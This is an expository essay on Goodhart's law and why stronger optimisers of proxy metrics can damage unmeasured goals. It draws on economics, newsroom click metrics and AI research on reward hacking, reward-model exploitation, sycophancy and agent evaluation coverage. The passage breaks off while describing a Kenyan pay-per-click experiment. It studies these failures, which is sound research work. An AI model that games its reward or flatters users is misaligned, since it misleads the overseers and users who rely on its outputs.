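# Why stronger optimisers need better-specified, multifaceted objectives: from proxy metrics to societal values in AI systems

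## The argument and the terms it uses

Many computer systems search for whatever scores highest on a metric their designers chose. The metric usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as how useful a news story is to its readers. Economists and social scientists have warned since at least the 1970s that pursuing such a metric too hard can damage what it stands for, and AI researchers have added that the damage should grow as systems get better at searching. One proposed remedy is to build more of what people care about into the metric, including things that matter to a whole community, such as fairness and diversity.

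Facebook ran into the problem with its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees. Headlines that teased readers and held back what the story was about drew many clicks, which moved the posts up the list and showed them to more people, according to Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014). This gave publishers a reason to write such headlines. But when Facebook surveyed its users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook began to demote posts that people clicked and quickly left. That helped, but according to Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016), publishers were still relying on teasing headlines two years later and users were still asking for clearer ones.

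### Objectives, proxies and optimisers

An *objective* is the quantity or instruction that designers build or train a system to pursue. The *true goal* is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. In Facebook's case, the true goal was something like a feed worth reading, and clicks were the proxy. Clicks are one form of *engagement*, the recorded behaviour of users, which also includes replies, shares and time spent. People's answers to the survey were their *stated preference*, which is also a proxy, since people can misjudge or misreport what they want. Fortune (2016) described the company's dilemma as whether to go by what people do or by what they say they want.

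An *optimiser* is anything that searches for options that score high on an objective. It can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm. In the News Feed, both the software that sorted the posts and the publishers who wrote headlines to suit it were optimisers. *Optimisation strength* is how widely an optimiser can search and how reliably it finds the highest-scoring options. An editor who drafts three headlines and guesses which will draw the most clicks is a weak optimiser. A program that drafts ten thousand, tests them on readers and keeps the most clicked has the same objective but is a far stronger optimiser.

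A *ranking algorithm* orders the items on a feed or search page. It collects candidates, predicts how a given user would respond to each, turns the predictions into a score and sorts by it. YouTube lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes among the signals behind its recommendations. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, and the rule that turns several scores into one choice is called an *aggregation rule*.

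*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The results can be surprising because nobody tells the program how to do the task. TDWI (2026), a trade publisher, retells two examples. A robot rewarded for moving quickly made itself very tall and fell over, which covered ground faster than it could walk. A simulated racing boat drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true goal or bypassing it.

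A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained on a simple objective, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the words that did come next. A model with only this training continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore ask people to rate or compare its answers, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model further by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output as the reward. This reward can differ from what people want, because raters can approve of a bad answer and the reward model can mispredict the raters' judgements.

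### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described its origin in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2015). In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target. They chose monetary aggregates, which are measures of the amount of money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observations.

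The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it looked worst for the very aggregates the banks had chosen. An aggregate with the best record in the country probably owed some of that record to luck, so it would have disappointed a little even if the banks had not chosen it. But losing that luck should have made it ordinary rather than the worst.

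The American social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea first. He argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt the statistic, and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) distinguishes Campbell's insight, that participants exploit a measure, from Goodhart's, that an inference about a system can fail when the rules change. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities that drew on an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is memorable, but it doesn't explain why the measure fails or allow for how hard anyone pursues it.

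Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the reasons in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, every possible state of the world *s* has a true value *G(s)*, which the decision-maker cannot observe, and an observable proxy value *M(s)*. The decision-maker accepts only states where *M(s)* reaches a threshold *c*, so raising *c* means optimising harder. They distinguish four ways the relationship between *G* and *M* breaks down as *c* rises.

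*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus random noise. The states with the highest scores then score well partly because they are good and partly by luck. If true values and noise both follow a bell curve around zero with equal spread, a state that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. Manheim gives the example of height in basketball. Tall people play better on average, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. The effect occurs with every inexact proxy. It is fairly harmless in this simple form, because a higher score still means a better result on average, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests.

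*Extremal* Goodhart does more damage and occurs when selection pushes into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the decision-maker's action breaks the relationship. For example, building many windmills where the wind was strongest changes the wind there, so the original measurements no longer describe the site.

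*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with goals of their own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Facebook's publishers are another example. Goodhart himself later worked out a version for machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a scoring formula to unaltered past data and publishes it, after which the people it scores alter their own data at some cost. If the formula gives a variable weight *β* and an alteration of size *a* costs *ca*²/2, the best alteration is *β/c*, which raises the score by *β*²/*c*. Doubling the weight on a variable therefore quadruples the distortion. In this model, a statistician who knows the costs can correct for the expected inflation by subtracting it in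 advance. People still waste effort altering their data, because anyone who stopped would score too low.

### The four premises

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, made an early and general case that Goodhart's law matters more for AI than for the institutions in which people first noticed it. Their starting point is a definition. To train a neural network is to find the settings that reduce a cost function, a number that scores the network's errors. In Strathern's terms the measure is the target from the first day. The wider argument about stronger optimisers, of which theirs is one statement, comes down to four premises:

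1. In open-ended settings, any objective that people can write down measures only part of what they want.
2. Optimising that objective hard enough costs them some of the part it leaves out.
3. Stronger optimisers push harder and find options that weaker ones miss, so they cause larger losses.
4. Adding the missing values to the objective reduces the loss.

"Open-ended" excludes cases such as board games, where the rules fix both the moves and what counts as winning. Even there people make mistakes. Thomas and Uminsky mention a copy of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when its rules allowed passing. The first premise is easier to believe outside games. Thomas and Uminsky also describe a project to predict strokes from medical records, in which accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records showed who had gone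 to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Manheim adds a deeper difficulty, that the goal itself may be unclear or contradictory. If members of a committee want incompatible things, there may be no measure that even correlates with what all of them want.

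Thomas and Uminsky support the second premise with a study of English hospitals under waiting-time targets in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff for the emergency department, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances. In official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, compared with 69% in a survey of patients. The qualifier "hard enough" matters because a mild push on waiting times may well have helped everyone. Regressional Goodhart alone would only have made the gains smaller than they looked, so the premise needs a further mechanism, such as measured and unmeasured work competing for the same staff.

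Thomas and Uminsky picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show that the first two premises sometimes hold, but not how often. They offer very little evidence for the third premise. Thomas and Uminsky write that AI can be "even too efficient" at optimising metrics, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on the power behind the optimisation, but neither paper compares a weaker optimiser with a stronger one. Academic publishing suggests what such a comparison might look like. Scholars were already splitting their research into smaller papers to raise their publication counts. *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* (2026) describes how language models now speed up drafting, which could weaken the link between how much a scholar publishes and how much the scholar understands. A more capable system may also understand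 better what its designers meant, which is an objection to the third premise, but that understanding helps only if something in the system's training rewards acting on it.

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three, and the first one counts against it. If every objective that people can write is partial, an objective with more terms is partial too. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, and Google (2021) has since conceded that not all watch time is equal. The fourth premise is only that the loss is smaller when *narrow objectives*, which count one or a few things, are replaced with *multifaceted* ones, which count several distinct things at once. The additions that have attracted most interest are *societal values*, which are things people value for a community as a whole, such as fair treatment of groups, diversity of views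 or low political hostility.

Thomas and Uminsky seem to support this when they recommend a "slate of metrics", arguing that several measures are harder to game than one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, integrity and quality of work. But they also warn against combining the metrics into a single score, and they recommend considering them alongside first-hand accounts and involving the people affected. A partner awarding bonuses can do that, but a ranking algorithm has to place one post above another millions of times an hour. It needs a rule for combining the metrics, which the advice to keep them separate doesn't provide.

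### What the argument does not claim

Metrics can still be useful. "I am not opposed to metrics", wrote Thomas (2019) in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, the post that grew into the paper with Uminsky. Manheim credits metrics with real improvements in medicine, education and business. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) addresses the rating of British universities, the subject that prompted Strathern's sentence, and recommends keeping the numbers as diagnostic tools that raise questions rather than settle them. The trouble begins when someone maximises the number. Monetary aggregates, for example, were informative as long as central banks only watched them. Watching a number without maximising it is harder in AI, because developers must give a model some number to improve in training. They can, however, hold other measures out of training and use them only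 as checks.

The argument also doesn't assume that the machine is malicious. The boat that circled for bonuses did what its objective rewarded, and regressional Goodhart requires only noise. People who game a measure mostly want ordinary things, such as readers for a publisher or a good rating for a hospital. An AI system that deliberately worked against its makers would be a separate danger, with its own evidence. Inspecting a system for bad intentions would not reveal the failure described here, which lies in the gap between the objective and what people wanted from the system.

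## Why optimising an incomplete objective can harm what it leaves out

The English hospitals that cancelled operations to meet their waiting-time targets had limited staff, so every nurse they moved to the emergency department was taken from other work. Economists had modelled this problem in general terms long before anyone applied the model to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from an employee but can measure only some of them.

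A teacher can spend an hour either drilling pupils for a test or getting them interested in the subject. On a fixed salary, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer either, and most teachers will do some of both. A bonus for test scores rewards only the drilling. The larger the bonus, the more time the teacher spends drilling and, because the school day is limited, the less time is left for getting pupils interested in the subject.

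This helped explain why so many contracts simply specify a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that the standard theory of the time, which weighed the benefit of performance pay against the risk it puts on employees, could not explain this. In their model, a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has good measures of output and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus. A strong response makes things worse if it draws effort away from work that the employer cannot measure.

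The result holds only if the tasks compete for the same effort. If drilling also made pupils interested in the subject, the bonus would do no harm. The employee must also be doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, because otherwise there would be none to lose. Language models plausibly meet this second condition, since their first round of training gives them many useful habits, such as writing clearly, that a later reward may not measure.

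### Trading away what the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same problem for AI systems. It describes the world by *L* attributes, each a number measuring something people care about. The true goal is a utility function *U*, which rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, *C(s)* ≤ 0, determines which states *s* are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so having more of one thing leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value.

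The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

If an omitted attribute were still above its floor in the final state, the system could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then go up, so the state could not have been final. This proof does not depend on how much people value the omitted attribute, so the system will give up a lot of it for a tiny gain in the proxy.

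The theorem depends on the assumption that lowering any omitted attribute always frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy. This is realistic when attributes compete for screen space or hospital staff, but it fails when the omitted attribute supports the measured one. For example, if readers buy a newspaper because they trust it, an optimiser of sales has a reason to protect that trust even though the objective omits it.

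Theorem 1 leaves open whether people end up worse off, since the floor of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content helps show when they do. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality (whether people's interactions are meaningful), diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the values' squares at 100. The designers can measure ad revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they include only those two in the proxy.

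Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement quality and plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The starting numbers are illustrative, since the paper gives none. The floor of zero is also an addition, needed because the square of a negative number would use up room instead of freeing it.

| What the system maximises | State it reaches | Utility |
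|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| Revenue and quality, partway | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| Revenue and quality, to the end | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Revenue, quality and diversity, to the end | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| All four, to the end | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

At first the incomplete proxy helps. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3 units of room, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13, so the early trades gain much more than they give up. The overall gains end at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, each unit of revenue or quality requires giving up more than a unit of diversity or well-being, but the system keeps trading because its proxy is still rising. Someone who watched only the first half of the process would conclude that the proxy was excellent.

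Adding diversity to the proxy raises the final utility in this example, as does adding any other missing attribute. Maximising *k* of the four attributes to the end gives a utility of 10√*k*, which is 10 for one attribute and 20 for all four. But whether a partial objective leaves people better off than before depends on the starting state. If the system had started from a state worth 18, the three-attribute objective would also have done harm, lowering utility to about 17.3.

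The harm in the table is mild because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. The main condition is that for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is *compact*. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. When this holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, maximising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually push utility below *u*, however low *u* is. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the system maximises without utility staying low.

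A smaller example shows the condition's effect. Suppose there are two attributes, which can add up to at most zero, and an attribute at level *s* contributes 1 − *e*<sup>−*s*</sup> to utility, so successive gains add less utility and successive losses subtract more. The system starts at (0, 0), where utility is 0. If it maximises only the first attribute, it drives the second to its floor. With a floor of −1 it ends at (1, −1), where utility is about −1.1, and with a floor of −5 it ends at (5, −5), where utility is about −146. If utility were instead the sum of the two attributes, all of these states would be worth exactly 0, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm however far the system optimised it.

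So the theorem relies on people wanting a balance, which seems right for most things they value. Hardly anyone would give up all diversity in their feed for ever more ad revenue. The assumption that what the proxy omits has a low floor is more doubtful and varies by case. A feed's diversity can fall no lower than a single viewpoint, but it is hard to name a limit to how hostile a community can become. The theorem also assumes that the system fully maximises one fixed proxy. If people can stop the system or update the proxy as they go, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the system can reliably raise utility, as long as it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

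### Evaluating AI agents

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent's output has *N* qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the developer's evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent has limited effort, which in practice means limited computation.

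People give quality *i* a true weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the evaluation gives it a weight *r<sub>i</sub>*. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation, rather than people's actual goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if an evaluated quality had the weight *λr<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *λ*)*w<sub>i</sub>* and any other quality had only (1 − *λ*)*w<sub>i</sub>*. The *distortion index* of a quality is this effective weight divided by the true weight. Qualities outside the evaluation always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than an ideal agent with the same budget would give them.

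For example, suppose people care equally about whether a chatbot's answers please the user, are accurate, and state their uncertainty, so each quality has a true weight of 1. The evaluation gives pleasing the user a weight of 2, accuracy 0.5 and uncertainty 0. If *λ* is 0.5, the distortion indices are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. If quality also grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 73% of its effort into pleasing the user, 18% into accuracy and 8% into uncertainty. An ideal agent would put a third into each. This is one explanation of *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Human raters can find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasant wrong one, so a reward model trained on their ratings overvalues pleasantness.

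Developers can often compute how a reward model responds to each quality, which few employers can do for the incentives they set. Wang and Huang therefore suggest calculating the index before release to find out which qualities are at risk. The index is a rougher guide than they imply, because it ranks qualities by effort only if people value them equally and they are equally hard to produce. They also treat any index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but total effort is fixed, so each index has to be compared with the others. With indices of 5, 1.1 and 0.5 in the example above, the quality with an index of 1.1 would get about 5% of the effort instead of a third.

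The theorem also supports less than the paper's title suggests. It compares the agent with an ideal one, and does not show that optimisation makes the neglected qualities worse than before. In the chatbot example, doubling the agent's budget doubles the effort it puts into everything, including the quality the evaluation ignores. The result also depends on *λ* being above zero, because an agent that had fully taken on people's goals would show no distortion, however little the evaluation covered.

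Wang and Huang's more worrying result is that the number of qualities to check can grow with the square of the number of tools an agent has. Each tool adds at least one quality, which is whether the agent uses it properly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one correctly to the next. With *T* tools and a fraction *α* of pairs that interact, there are at least *T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2 qualities. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation also grows with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang think no developer could sustain.

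The count includes every pair of tools, whether or not it matters to users. If most pairs rarely cause trouble, coverage can fall a long way while the loss to users hardly changes. The paper does not prove that the loss must rise as coverage falls.

Developers could also skip the list of qualities and have a single evaluator judge the finished work as a whole. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, which loses almost all the information. But in their model, people's true goal is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what people want. A single score is therefore enough if every quality affects it by the right amount. That is still very hard to achieve with a hundred tools, mainly because the work is hard to judge well, however many scores the evaluator gives.

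### When a higher score still means a better result

Other researchers study only the size of the proxy's errors, not what it omits. They write the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and ask how well the options with the very highest proxy scores meet the true goal. The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are thousands of times richer. Formally, a tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential *e*<sup>−*tx*</sup>.

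Suppose first that the error is independent of the true goal, so that good and bad options are equally likely to be overrated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is light-tailed and the true goal has no upper limit, harder optimisation improves the true goal without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has a lighter tail, the gains eventually vanish, and the highest-scoring options are on average no better than options picked without looking at the score. This happens because an enormous score can come from either an enormously good option or an enormous error, and when enormous errors are much more common, the error nearly always explains the score.

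When developers train a language model on a reward model, they usually limit how far it can drift from its starting point by subtracting a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a statistical measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that this does not help if the reward has a heavy tail. For example, suppose the reward model overrates certain answers by 100,000 points, and the original model would produce them once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. A new model that gives such an answer once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 100 points without giving better answers. Its KL divergence is only about 0.03, because its behaviour has barely changed.

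Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of these models would overrate, the best example they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. This is reassuring about heavy tails, at least for those models and that search method, but less so about harm, because the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is.

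They give an example of how much it matters that the proxy's error is independent of true quality. True quality follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers. For middling answers, within one unit of the average, it adds a light-tailed random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy looks unbiased. But excellent answers produce scores above 6 about once in a billion draws, while middling answers produce them about once in a thousand, so selecting for very high scores almost always yields middling answers.

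Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more generally and named the possible outcomes. In the benign case, the proxy becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the top-scoring options, but the true goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the true goal stops short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls towards its minimum.

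They found the benign case when the goal and the error together follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, then options that score above a high threshold *m* have an average true value of roughly *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). This average rises in proportion to the threshold, much as in the simplest kind of Goodhart effect, where a higher score means a smaller but real improvement.

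The example of the strong case uses a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the true goal is lowest. Headlines might work like this if the most misleading ones attract the most undeserved clicks. In one version of the example, doubling a high threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter. In another version, with a lighter tail, the value falls to an eighth. The danger therefore depends at least as much on whether the proxy overrates the worst options most as on how heavy the tail is.

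*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance which case a real system is in, because measuring the error requires knowing the true goal, and developers who could write that down would not need a proxy. It concludes that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should limit how hard they optimise. The argument about measurement is sound for very strong optimisation, where the outcome depends on options that nobody has seen. But developers can learn something about ordinary errors by checking samples of a system's work against careful human judgement. Not knowing which case applies is also no evidence that it is the worst one, which Majka and El-Mhamdi reached only by constructing a particular distribution.

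### Why the true goal can turn downwards

In the tail results, optimisation means picking from a fixed collection of options. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead examines the path a system takes during training. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space. Training moves the policy as far as possible in the direction of the proxy, but people want it to go as far as possible in the direction of the true goal.

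Away from any constraints, moving in the direction that improves a proxy also improves the true goal, provided the two goals' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. At a constraint, improving the proxy further can make the true goal worse. For example, someone walks east across a field, where the proxy counts steps east and the true goal counts steps east and steps north equally. Each step east scores one point on both. The walker then reaches a wall that slants to the south-east, so each further step east also requires two steps south. Following the wall still gains one proxy point for each step east, but loses one point of the true goal.

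If north had counted only a fifth as much as east in the true goal, following the same wall would still have gained 0.6 points per step. This is why a proxy that points nearly the same way as the goal is safer. The harm is delayed because the path meets more walls as training goes on, and each stretch raises the proxy more slowly than the last, which makes it more likely that the true goal is falling.

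Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated goals and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate for chatbots or news feeds. The experiments do show that the pattern is common but not universal, and that it can occur without heavy tails or anyone gaming the measure. The walls play the same part as the constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but here the proxy may include everything people care about and only weight it wrongly.

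### Proxies that can never mislead

Ideally, a proxy would be safe however hard a system optimises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because whenever it scores one set of clean rooms above another, the owner values the first set at least as much.

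That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, while the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

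If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists except in some degenerate cases. The original theorem did not exclude one of these cases, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. Knowing that an unhackable proxy exists does not help developers find it, because checking a candidate requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies.

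The impossibility result depends on the huge range of policies considered and the strictness of the definition. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if no system would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. In the cleaning example, the robot has no incentive to neglect the kitchen, because cleaning it does not leave the attic any less clean. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking.

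*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that comes closer to what people worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, the recommender system that went from 16 to 14.1 was hacking its proxy, but the one that ended at 17.3 was not, even though both drove community well-being to zero.

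A system that plans using a mistaken model of the world can do harm even if its reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to this case. Over a wide enough range of policies, any mistaken model either ranks the policies correctly, gives no useful ranking, or ranks a worse policy above a better one.

### Objectives that are complete

The last of these results assumes a gap between the system's predictions and the world. The others assume a gap between the objective and what people want, which may be negligible for some tasks. Wang and Huang accept that evaluation could cover everything in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its specification requires, but they think this is unrealistic for general AI.

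Machine-checked mathematics is a clear counterexample to the idea that optimising hard is dangerous in itself. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Developers can reward an AI system for each proof the checker accepts. A confident tone or impressive length doesn't affect the result, and there is no human rater to flatter. Barring a bug in the checker, an accepted proof is a real proof of the stated theorem, so the error in the proxy is zero and has no tail, and the system can't trade away correctness for reward. AI systems made large gains in machine-checked mathematics in 2026, and stronger search produced more proofs without making the accepted ones any less valid.

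The remaining weak point is the statement of the theorem. Suppose someone wants a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem for cubes and asks for whole numbers where *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, but forgets to require that they be positive. The system can answer 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker will rightly accept it. A stronger system might find subtler gaps than a weaker one. People can guard against this by checking the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

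The objective also covers only whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians want proofs they can understand and theorems worth proving. Rewarding a system only for accepted proofs encourages neither, so it could fill a library with true but trivial theorems. Similarly, a program can fully meet its specification and still be slow or impossible to maintain.

So premise 1 rightly excludes tasks where people can fully state what counts as success. Such tasks can be difficult and valuable, as mathematical proof is. Premise 2 is worded too broadly. It holds only when the system keeps optimising after the early gains run out, and either the omitted values compete with the measured ones or the proxy overrates bad options. A news feed competes for a fixed amount of its users' attention, and nobody has written a specification of a good news feed that a program could check.

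## Attention as the objective in newspapers and social media feeds

Newspapers have long sold their readers' attention to advertisers, but the journalists who chose the stories had only a rough idea of what attracted it. Researchers who observed newsrooms before the internet found that print journalists took little interest in circulation figures, audience surveys or even readers' letters, as Petre recounts in *The Traffic Factories* (2015). The journalists pictured a typical reader, usually a member of their own family, and relied on colleagues and bosses to tell them whether a story was good.

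Even an editor who cared only about circulation would have been a weak optimiser. Circulation figures covered a whole edition, so they didn't show which story sold the paper, and the editor couldn't find out how many copies a different front page would have sold. Live click counts, headline tests and ranking algorithms have since removed these limits, each allowing publishers to compare more options and learn the result sooner.

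### Live click counts

Web analytics replaced the single figure for an edition with a figure for each story, updated as people read. Between 2011 and 2015 Petre studied Chartbeat, which sells a dashboard of live reader numbers, and two of its customers, *The New York Times* and the blog network Gawker Media.

Gawker displayed its most-read stories on a large screen and publicly ranked its writers by traffic. Managers also calculated each writer's salary per thousand visitors and expected it to stay at or below $20. A writer paid $5,000 a month would have needed 250,000 monthly visitors. Writers who missed the target for long risked losing their jobs.

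Petre found that writers repeated whatever had worked before. One writer's examples were unhinged letters, cute children and friendships between animals of different species. Because hits were hard to predict, writers also posted as often as they could, which one compared to buying lottery tickets. This left less time for long, reported features. Editors were glad to have these features, but then felt pressure to make up the lost traffic. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this trade-off.

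Gawker's owner, Nick Denton, also wanted writers to talk with readers in the comments, and management told them to join the discussion on at least 80% of their posts. Some writers told Petre that they could meet the target by replying "great point!". Real conversations took time away from writing the posts that brought in visitors. The company then offered a bonus for good participation, but it had no agreed way to measure it, and writers questioned whether the bonus was fair. Gawker had added conversation with readers to its objective, but traffic, which it could count, still dominated.

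*The New York Times* used the same company's software very differently. Reporters generally could not see the numbers, and editors mostly used them to confirm decisions they had already made. Angèle Christin, a communication scholar, found a similar contrast when she followed journalists at one American and one French publication, according to Stanford (2018). The French writers cared more about clicks, which they took as a sign of their influence on public debate, while the Americans treated clicks as a technical game, separate from their professional identity. Christin had expected less interest in clicks in France because the state subsidises the news media heavily. Journalists using the same software clearly did not all pursue clicks equally hard, though with only one newsroom in each country, the contrast may reflect the two publications as much as national culture.

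Christin also argued that clickbait can do some good if it pays for serious reporting. One part of a newsroom could chase traffic to fund the other. Gawker's editor had tried a version of this for two weeks in 2012, with writers taking turns posting purely for page views, according to American Journalism Review's *Pay-Per-Visit Debate* (2014). Nieman Lab reported that his suggestions included "dancing cat videos", but that he ruled out photo galleries and pornographic or racist posts. Such an arrangement limits how much of the newsroom maximises clicks, but it helps serious reporting only if the owner spends the money on it.

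### Paying writers by the click

An experiment in Kenya gives better evidence of how click targets change the news than a comparison of Gawker and *The New York Times*, which differed in too many ways. For *Incentivizing Engagement* (2025), Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues worked with an online news outlet that paid freelance writers 100 Kenyan shillings per article, a little under a dollar. For five months from September 2017, the outlet kept 72 writers on this contract and moved 74 others, chosen at random, to one that paid by page views. Under the new contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing, one with 800 views earned the original 100 shillings, and each further thousand views added 12 shillings.

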